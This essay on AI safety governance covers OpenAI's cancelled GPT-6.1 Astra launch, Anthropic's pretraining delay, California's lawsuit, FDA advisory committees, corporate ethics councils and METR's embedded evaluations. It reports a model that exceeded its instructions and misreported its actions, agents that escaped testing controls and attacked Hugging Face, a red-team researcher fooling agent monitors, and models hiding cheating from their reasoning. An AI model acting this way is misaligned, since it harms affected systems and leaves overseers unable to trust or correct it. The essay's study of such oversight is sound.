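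A model can also fall short of its predecessor without being worse than older products. According to Futurum Group, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore had a fairly demanding standard to meet. OpenAI has not published the scores, the size of the decline or the pass mark. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, supported the cancellation but pointed out that no one can tell from the published information how likely this model was to cause harm.

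It is also unclear which rule the model failed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for honesty. The cancellation fits better with the launch rules OpenAI adopted after it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in 2025. Under those rules, deception and unreliability can block a launch. If OpenAI applied them here, the GPT-4o mistake led to its testers having more influence over launches in 2026.

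The role of OpenAI's safety bodies is the largest gap in the story. The press accounts do not mention a recommendation from the internal Safety Advisory Group or an order from the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can stop a release. KTVU attributed the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. Two explanations fit the public evidence. Jain's team may have advised against release and Altman may have agreed, in which case advice was enough because the chief executive accepted it. Or the committee may have told him that it would not approve the release, in which case a formal veto worked, possibly without anyone having to use it.

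Fazl Barez, who leads the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford's Martin School, told the Science Media Centre that it was great news that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests. But he wanted outsiders to be able to find out how companies make such decisions, and he did not think those decisions should depend on a company's voluntary process.

The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, on the eve of its annual developer conference and on the same day Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI kept the benefit of its investment. It will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and give it more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It could also sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, in the meantime, and having an acceptable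 alternative made it easier to act on the unfavourable finding.

There was also a commercial case for cancelling, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate releasing it. The cancellation shows that alignment tests can stop a flagship launch when the faults they find would also hurt customers. A model that served its customers well but endangered other people would be a harder test of the safety staff's influence.

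Barez also doubted the planned remedy. Training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem, he said, and OpenAI needs evidence that any improvement holds outside those tests. If the next version passes the same two tests, OpenAI's safety staff will have weaker grounds for objecting than they had in September, but they will still have to decide whether the model has become more honest or has only learned what the tests reward.

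The decision covered release to the public. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's own staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that oversteps its limits may be more dangerous inside the company, where it could reach unreleased models and internal code.

### Anthropic delays a model without an incident

Anthropic's delay is unusual because the company did not blame an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He did not say who had proposed the higher standard or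 whether anyone had opposed it.

A change in Anthropic's risk assessment may have contributed. In August, the company raised its rating of the risk of its models misbehaving from "very low" to "low", as The Indian Express reported. This was a few months before the delay became public.

The several dozen people Anthropic moved first came mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams, according to Mathur. They went to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The next hundred or more include some of the company's senior technical leaders. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

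Much of this work makes the weights harder to steal. That protects the public, but the weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, and even a company with no interest in safety would want to guard them. The alignment work is better evidence of concern for other people. Moving staff out of pretraining is also a small sacrifice while no pretraining is going on. It will be a larger one if they are still working on safety once the training run starts.

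Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the next stage of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower to expose it. There is firmer evidence of a delay in Anthropic's October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. As Tech Trenches found, the company had already told investors there that it had recently delayed pretraining "for more than a month". But the prospectus does not show whether the computers would have been busy with other work anyway.

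The hold on releases is harder to assess. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays costly. Yet Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so it still had new products to sell when it listed.

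During the 14-day wait, staff can still use the previous model to develop future ones, so Anthropic gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one. The exemption for safety research may matter more than the number of days. A project that teaches a model to follow complicated instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic decides whether it counts as safety research. Tech Trenches pointed out that Amodei doesn't mention anyone in his essay who would check that Anthropic waits the 14 days or log which projects used the new model.

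When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, it argued that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, according to PC Gamer. In the autumn it delayed a model anyway, while Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. A six-week delay is much shorter than the open-ended pause the old pledge could have required, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought circumstances had also changed. He guessed that Chinese developers were falling behind, and noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. If he is right, waiting put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than before, and a rule making its rivals wait would have had a similar effect.

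### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. No court has tested its allegations.

Attorney General Rob Bonta claims the Hugging Face breach was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, did not follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. It could include many minor events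 that staff stopped immediately, or some that nobody has yet made public.

Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Whether giving safety staff more say would have helped depends on which it did. If a researcher understood the signs and managers ignored her, a right to stop the test might have prevented the attack. If nobody understood them, that right would have made no difference, and OpenAI needed better monitoring or more people to read the results. The earlier report that a team noticed messages between agents in May but didn't understand them suggests that OpenAI missed at least that warning.

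Before the suit, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. It promised more isolated test environments and significantly more spending on ways to intervene quickly. Its chief scientist had said that the company underestimated the model. OpenAI and California therefore agree that the safeguards were inadequate but disagree about whether the company knew this beforehand.

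The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta sent the company a subpoena in September and says he received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This suggests that outsiders will learn little about what OpenAI's safety staff advised unless a court orders the company to hand over its records. It does not prove that OpenAI is hiding anything, since companies often dispute how much a subpoena entitles a government to see.

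### Why the companies held back

Recent incidents best explain OpenAI's two pauses, because each pause followed a specific failure and OpenAI used the first to repair the systems that had failed. Amodei also named the Hugging Face breach in September as one of two warning signs behind his call for a slowdown, along with early signs of AI improving itself. But the incidents cannot explain why Anthropic held back Mythos in the spring. Security concerns better explain that decision, the restricted cyber functions, and the clusters that protect Anthropic's weights.

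Fear of liability probably played some part, since a cancelled launch could help OpenAI persuade a judge that it took reasonable care. Florida had sued the company in June, and the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, later asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget. California's investigation was also under way when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but the state didn't sue until seven weeks later, so its lawsuit cannot have caused the decision.

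Public warnings can also create legal trouble. California cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company should have foreseen one. An executive who publishes a safety researcher's fears may later have to explain why he went ahead despite them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers liability a vital tool but does not think it gives companies enough reason to be cautious by itself.

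Critics prefer to explain these cases as publicity. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found people who read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the share sale and others who thought it did not go nearly far enough. Tech Trenches observed that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 had repeatedly come near a product launch or a financing event, but conceded that it could not prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic launched products and raised money so often that year that almost any date would have fallen near one or the other. The order of events also makes a simple publicity stunt less likely. Before the listing, when praise might have helped sell shares, Anthropic mentioned the pretraining delay among the risks in its prospectus, and Amodei's essay came eleven days after trading began. OpenAI is also very unlikely to have wanted to announce a failed model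 on the eve of its developer conference.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but this is poor evidence that investors value caution, partly because index funds had to buy that day. The essay discussed Anthropic's delay of pretraining by more than a month, but investors had known about that since October. The share price was also volatile. Scripps News reported that the company's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, in less than two weeks.

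Some indirect evidence suggests that staff had influence. Altman said in September that the need to slow down had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in the preceding weeks. Employees at several companies were publicly warning about the danger, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned days before Amodei's essay that month. OpenAI's head of safety explained the cancelled launch to the press, which at least suggests that management was content to have her findings seen as the reason.

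Staff influence is also more compatible with the other explanations than it seems. Somebody had to run the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, find the security flaws and tell executives what the July breach meant. The incidents probably made executives more willing to listen to people who had been saying similar things for years. But no public record from 2026 describes a case in which a chief executive wanted to go ahead, a safety researcher objected, and a rule or a threat forced the executive to stop.

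## The record of advisory councils

Most safety researchers can only advise, and AI companies don't publish how often they follow the advice. The best count of how often a decision-maker follows expert advice it is free to reject comes from medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It can refer a difficult case to an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, with some members who represent patients, the community or industry. The committee usually votes on a question the FDA has written, and the FDA then makes its own decision.

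### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a committee voted. The FDA went against the committee's advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers, usually by declining to approve a product they had supported.

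This result matters to anyone who expects outside experts to add caution. FDA officials may be stricter than their advisers because the public blames them more for a harmful drug than for a missing one, and Zhang and colleagues mention reputation as a possible influence. Many of the refusals only delayed approval. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency turned down 48 new products its advisers had favoured and later approved 29 of them.

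The FDA was less cautious than its advisers about products already on sale. Committees voted 27 times on safety measures such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The agency did not follow their advice in 13 cases, and in 12 of these it had not taken the recommended step within a year. These votes are the closest match to advice that an AI company should restrict a model people already use, but the sample is small.

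Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, made a later count, which covers only drugs. Of 298 votes between 2010 and 2021, the FDA had acted in line with 262, or 88%, by November 2022. It had also followed 23 of 26 votes on safety measures, so some of the inaction in the earlier study may have been slowness. For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

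| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in agreement after one year | FDA in agreement by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

A third of the drugs that FDA advisory committees voted against eventually reached the market. Approval often came years after the vote, when there may have been new evidence, so the FDA was not necessarily overruling its advisers. But it seldom asked them to review a drug again. Six drugs went back to a committee after losing a vote, and all six won the second vote and were then approved.

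### Why agreement does not prove influence

The committees supported 71% of the new drugs in the later count, and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed 62% of the time. They actually agreed 88% of the time. Daval and colleagues suggest one explanation is that the agency and its advisers study the same clinical trials and could reach the same conclusion separately. The others are that the advisers persuade the agency, or that the agency arranges the meeting to favour the decision it wants.

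Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from an advisory committee's advice more often when the committee was divided. This is consistent with a clear vote carrying weight, but also with unclear evidence both dividing the committee and leading the agency to a different view.

The FDA also chooses when to consult its advisory committees. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, according to RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*. An agency could keep a strong record of following its advisers' recommendations by not consulting them when it expected them to object. For example, after its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, the FDA authorised the dose a few months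 later without reconvening the committee. A research review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets the decline in meetings as a sign that the agency seeks advice strategically. Daval and colleagues also mention the cost of meetings and disruption from the pandemic as possible reasons.

When the FDA does ask a committee for advice, ignoring it can damage the agency's reputation. The law requires committee meetings to be open to the public, except in rare cases, so anyone can hear the discussion and see how the members voted. In 2019 a committee voted 8–5 that the FDA should wait for the results of a further trial before deciding on a cancer drug, selinexor. The FDA approved it anyway, and critics could cite the vote. The agency did its reputation more harm by approving Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously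 against it. The FDA also cites favourable votes to reassure the public, which makes unfavourable ones harder to dismiss. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a public vote imposes a loss on a boss who overrules her subordinate.

Publishing its reasons for departing from advice would add to that loss, but the FDA does not always volunteer them. Citeline's *Advisory Committees* reports that stakeholders have asked the agency to explain such departures publicly, and that representatives of industry and a public interest group defended the votes as important for transparency and accountability. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, wanted to rely less on what he called "gladiator votes" and more on discussion (Citeline's *No Vote, No Mandate?*). Discussion can reveal doubts that a yes or no hides, but a vote is harder to misreport. If the joint safety board had voted on GPT-4 in public, Altman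 could hardly have misreported its decisions to OpenAI's directors.

The FDA's figures probably overstate how much influence advisers to an AI company could have. The agency sells none of the drugs it reviews, and a new drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. An AI company earns money from launching a model, and the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

### Google's council and Axon's board

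On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. It promised four meetings that year and a report on the discussions (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Within a week one person had declined the invitation (Bloomberg, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*). Thousands of employees backed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and immigration (Becker's Hospital Review, *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*). Google closed the council on 4 April in a note at the top of the original blog post.

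The council gave no advice, so it provides no evidence about whether Google would have listened. It does show that a company can cause itself a lot of trouble by choosing the members alone. Google wanted a range of perspectives, and a panel without conservatives could have drawn a different complaint. But nobody outside management had agreed to the selection, so only management had a reason to defend it.

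Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an advisory board that lasted long enough to leave a record of its influence. Its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. Rick Smith, the chief executive, gave both ethical and technical reasons, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), so he may have given up little by following the advice. Members also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, but acknowledged that the company had rejected other advice.

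The board then spent more than a year studying drones armed with Tasers. Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

On 2 June, days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place armed drones, linked to surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required. Nine members resigned on 6 June and published their reasons in the Policing Project's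 *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had not. For that person, the breach of process or the larger plan must have mattered more than the idea of an armed drone.

Axon halted the project the same day, as Balsamo (2022) reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. The resignations stopped the project when the vote had not, probably because they were public and embarrassing. But the halt was temporary. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw long-term opportunities for robots with less-lethal weapons, and in July it bought a drone maker, Sky-Hero. It had no armed drone for sale when The Markup asked that September.

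By then Axon had a new advisory council, led by one of its executive vice-presidents, which reviews a limited number of products a year. The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website. The members who resigned stopped the drones for a time, but they and the public lost their early view of what the company was planning.

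Axon followed its board's 2019 advice on facial recognition for six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a list of 6,341 people already flagged in police records. Smith said this was not a product launch, while Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough debate, testing and expert scrutiny, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada*. The technology may well have improved since 2019, so the trial does not necessarily contradict the board's advice, but the board was no longer in place to judge whether it did.

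### OpenAI's council and sexual content in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Its members study subjects such as mental health, child development and how people use technology. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported eight members, though OpenAI's page later listed six. Hours after the announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported that he had not warned his staff.

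The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources and internal documents, which the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members expressed strong reservations, and OpenAI told them it was going ahead. At a meeting in January 2026, they were angry and unanimous in their objections, though the article does not describe a formal vote. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access the sexual content. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

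In March OpenAI postponed the feature, which it had planned for the first quarter. It said it was prioritizing other products, and the Journal's sources also cited internal concerns and technical problems. One serious problem was that the system for estimating users' ages had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given up to 12 million of them access. In September the feature still had no launch date and the restrictions on erotica remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

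OpenAI has done what its advisers wanted, at least for now, without saying that it accepted their advice. The advisers may have had some influence, but OpenAI's own staff had raised several of the same dangers, and a faulty age check would worry any company facing lawsuits over harm to its users. OpenAI said in March that it still intended to launch the feature. If it launches the feature once the age check works, it will have dealt with the advisers' objection about children but not the one about dependence.

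The dispute also shows a limit of the council's expertise. Psychologists can estimate how many users would become dependent on an erotic chatbot, but that estimate doesn't settle whether adults should be free to take the risk. Some OpenAI employees thought the ban followed the same reasoning that had once made gay and transgender subjects taboo. Altman wrote that the company was not "the elected moral police of the world". Neither he nor the council was elected, and he had also suggested that erotica would bring growth and revenue.

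OpenAI seems to have listened more readily on smaller matters. According to its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), individual council members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts sent to parents when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI had already decided to build these features, and the experts advised on how to do it. Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts this pattern, in which a boss defers to experts on decisions that matter less to her.

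### Choices in designing a council

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses what such a board should be responsible for, its legal structure, its membership, how it should make decisions and whether they should bind the company, and the resources it needs. Information is perhaps the most important resource. Publication should be added to this list of design choices, given how much the FDA's committees gain from it.

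| Choice | Google, 2019 | Axon, to 2022 | OpenAI, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Panel created by the company | Company panel with written operating principles | Panel created by the company |
| Membership | Eight people from universities, business and policy, chosen by Google | Twelve academics, lawyers, activists and former police | Researchers on mental health and technology, chosen by OpenAI |
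| Scope | Hard cases under Google's AI principles | Policing products, including some not yet announced | Effects of ChatGPT and Sora, its video tool, on well-being |
| Information | Not set out | Early view of planned products | Regular meetings with company teams |
| Binding force | None | None, but Axon promised to consult | None |
| Publication | One report planned | Public reports | No commitment to publish advice |

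A council's legal form determines how easily a company can get rid of its critics. Google needed only a sentence in a blog post to close its council. A separate legal body with its own money would be harder to close. A contract could have turned Axon's promise to consult into a duty that a court might enforce. But a company may share less with an independent body, because it cannot control what that body does with secrets.

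A council's scope matters as much as its expertise. OpenAI's council is well qualified to discuss erotic chats, but its remit doesn't cover whether a model can break into computers. Of the three, only Axon's board is documented as having seen products early, which allowed it to object before the company had spent much on them. An AI company could give a council the same chance by consulting it before training starts, when plans are easiest to change.

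Making a council's decisions binding would give it a veto, with the mistakes and problems of legitimacy that a veto brings. A company could take a smaller step by agreeing not to announce or launch a product until the council has voted and management has answered in writing. Axon could still have chosen the drones under that rule, but Smith would first have had to explain why he was overruling eight of his twelve advisers. He would also have lost the speed that made the announcement possible.

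### Respectability without influence

Critics charge that such councils mainly make companies look responsible. Axon's conduct since 2022 supports this charge. In *Connected for Safety*, a sales announcement from November 2026, the company tells police forces and investors about its "independent" Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which submitted a shareholder proposal against the armed drones, complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council. OpenAI also got favourable publicity from naming its experts on the same day that Altman promised a feature they turned out to oppose.

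Axon's first advisory board kept facial recognition off the company's cameras for years, and its members saw other decisions change after they objected. A council's respectability can also give it power, because resignations by well-known members can put pressure on a company. Axon would have had little reason to halt its drone project if the nine members who resigned had been unknown. Members can resign only once, however, and the company may replace them with people less likely to do so.

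The charge is therefore too broad, but a company's statement that it consults experts is very weak evidence by itself. Better evidence would be a plan that management dropped after the council objected, or a written answer to advice it rejected. Outsiders can see neither unless someone publishes them, and for OpenAI's council they have had to rely on leaks.

Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who left Axon's board, concluded that ethics needs law as a "backstop". The FDA's committees get much of their influence from a law that opens their meetings to the public. If the agency dislikes a vote, it can avoid calling the next meeting, but it cannot close the meetings it does hold. Axon, by contrast, was free to take its old board's reports off its website.

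## What outside evaluators with inside access have found

Advisory councils depend largely on what a company chooses to tell them, but embedded evaluators work inside the developer and can check some of it themselves. In November 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, published the results of eleven weeks' work at Anthropic. The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

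### What an insider can see

Most outside testers reach a model through an API, which lets them send it tasks and read its answers. In June 2026, METR (2026) had more generous access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to some questions about risk. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. Other testers have managed less. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they worked.

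A tester with API access can see how a model behaves but not how it came to behave that way. Suppose a model never mentions cheating in its written reasoning. This is reassuring if nobody trained it to avoid the subject, but if training penalised every mention of cheating, the model may have learned to cheat without writing about it. An evaluator needs the training records to know which happened. Inside the company, she may also see earlier versions of the model, alarms triggered while staff were using it, and unreleased models.

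Outside evaluators with inside access can also test a company's defences. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, to see whether the software that monitors such agents would detect the misbehaviour. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) recounts that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have flagged the researcher almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

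On-site access is not enough if there is more material than investigators can read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

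Evaluators can strengthen the position of a company's own safety staff. A researcher whose manager doubts her result can ask an evaluator, whose pay the manager does not set, to repeat the test. If the evaluator may publish or brief the directors, the warning also reaches people the manager might not have told. But an executive can use a favourable outside review to overrule his own staff, even if the evaluators spent only a few weeks on a question the staff had studied for years. Evaluators also rarely know which files matter unless someone inside tells them.

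### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The speedup affects how long safety researchers have to prepare for each new danger. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

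Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, training efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and held about fifteen interviews with key staff that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met the evaluators often and helped collect and analyse the data. In a few cases the company withheld relevant information as too sensitive. These details come from METR's report, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

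METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied partly on an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are, or its earlier figures may have been too low. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger.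 Overall, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. At 80%, the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI's help, instead of to 1.9. But METR called the estimate very uncertain, and thought that other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025.

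Employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). An engineer who writes code ten times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

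METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because inside access let METR include newer models that the company had not released. METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions may be literally true, but a reader of the public one would probably not have guessed 1.97. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly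 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What Anthropic removed, and what it changed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement on the most important points. In an earlier METR pilot, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI removed little that was important to METR's conclusions, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

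Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is serious, but it justifies the same redactions as the first, so readers may suspect that the motive was commercial. Anthropic could have addressed that suspicion by letting a second outside team read the full text and report whether it agreed with METR. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full text.

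There are some reasons to trust METR here. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. It takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also disclosed that its staff disagreed about the result.

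In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outside evaluators face less of the pressure that Karnofsky described, so they can report a crossed threshold more freely.

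METR had apparently influenced Anthropic's account of this risk before. When it reviewed the company's February 2026 report, METR doubted that a staff survey could give reliable answers and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report and had already written a second version of the review to account for the changes.

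It is harder to show that METR has changed what Anthropic does. After the November report, McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions and promised new steps on safety and security, as well as the company's own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy. Less than four weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining, and an Associated Press story carried by WPXI mentioned the report and the delay together. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus, so the published report cannot have caused it. The evaluators were talking to Anthropic's researchers throughout that period and may have had some influence, but nobody has said so publicly.

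### OpenAI's promise and its pilot

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish described METR's review of Anthropic as separate work that began well before the pledge, so the review does not show that Anthropic has kept its promise.

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Each organisation studies a different part of the company's safety work. Mowshowitz described the terms at length.

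| Evaluator | Question | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Did the largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that OpenAI missed? | Not set out | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After redaction |
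| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results, safety case documents, approved researchers | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What do a model's inner workings show about faults in training? | Not set out | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

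Apollo's task comes closest to testing a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that determined testing does not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them.

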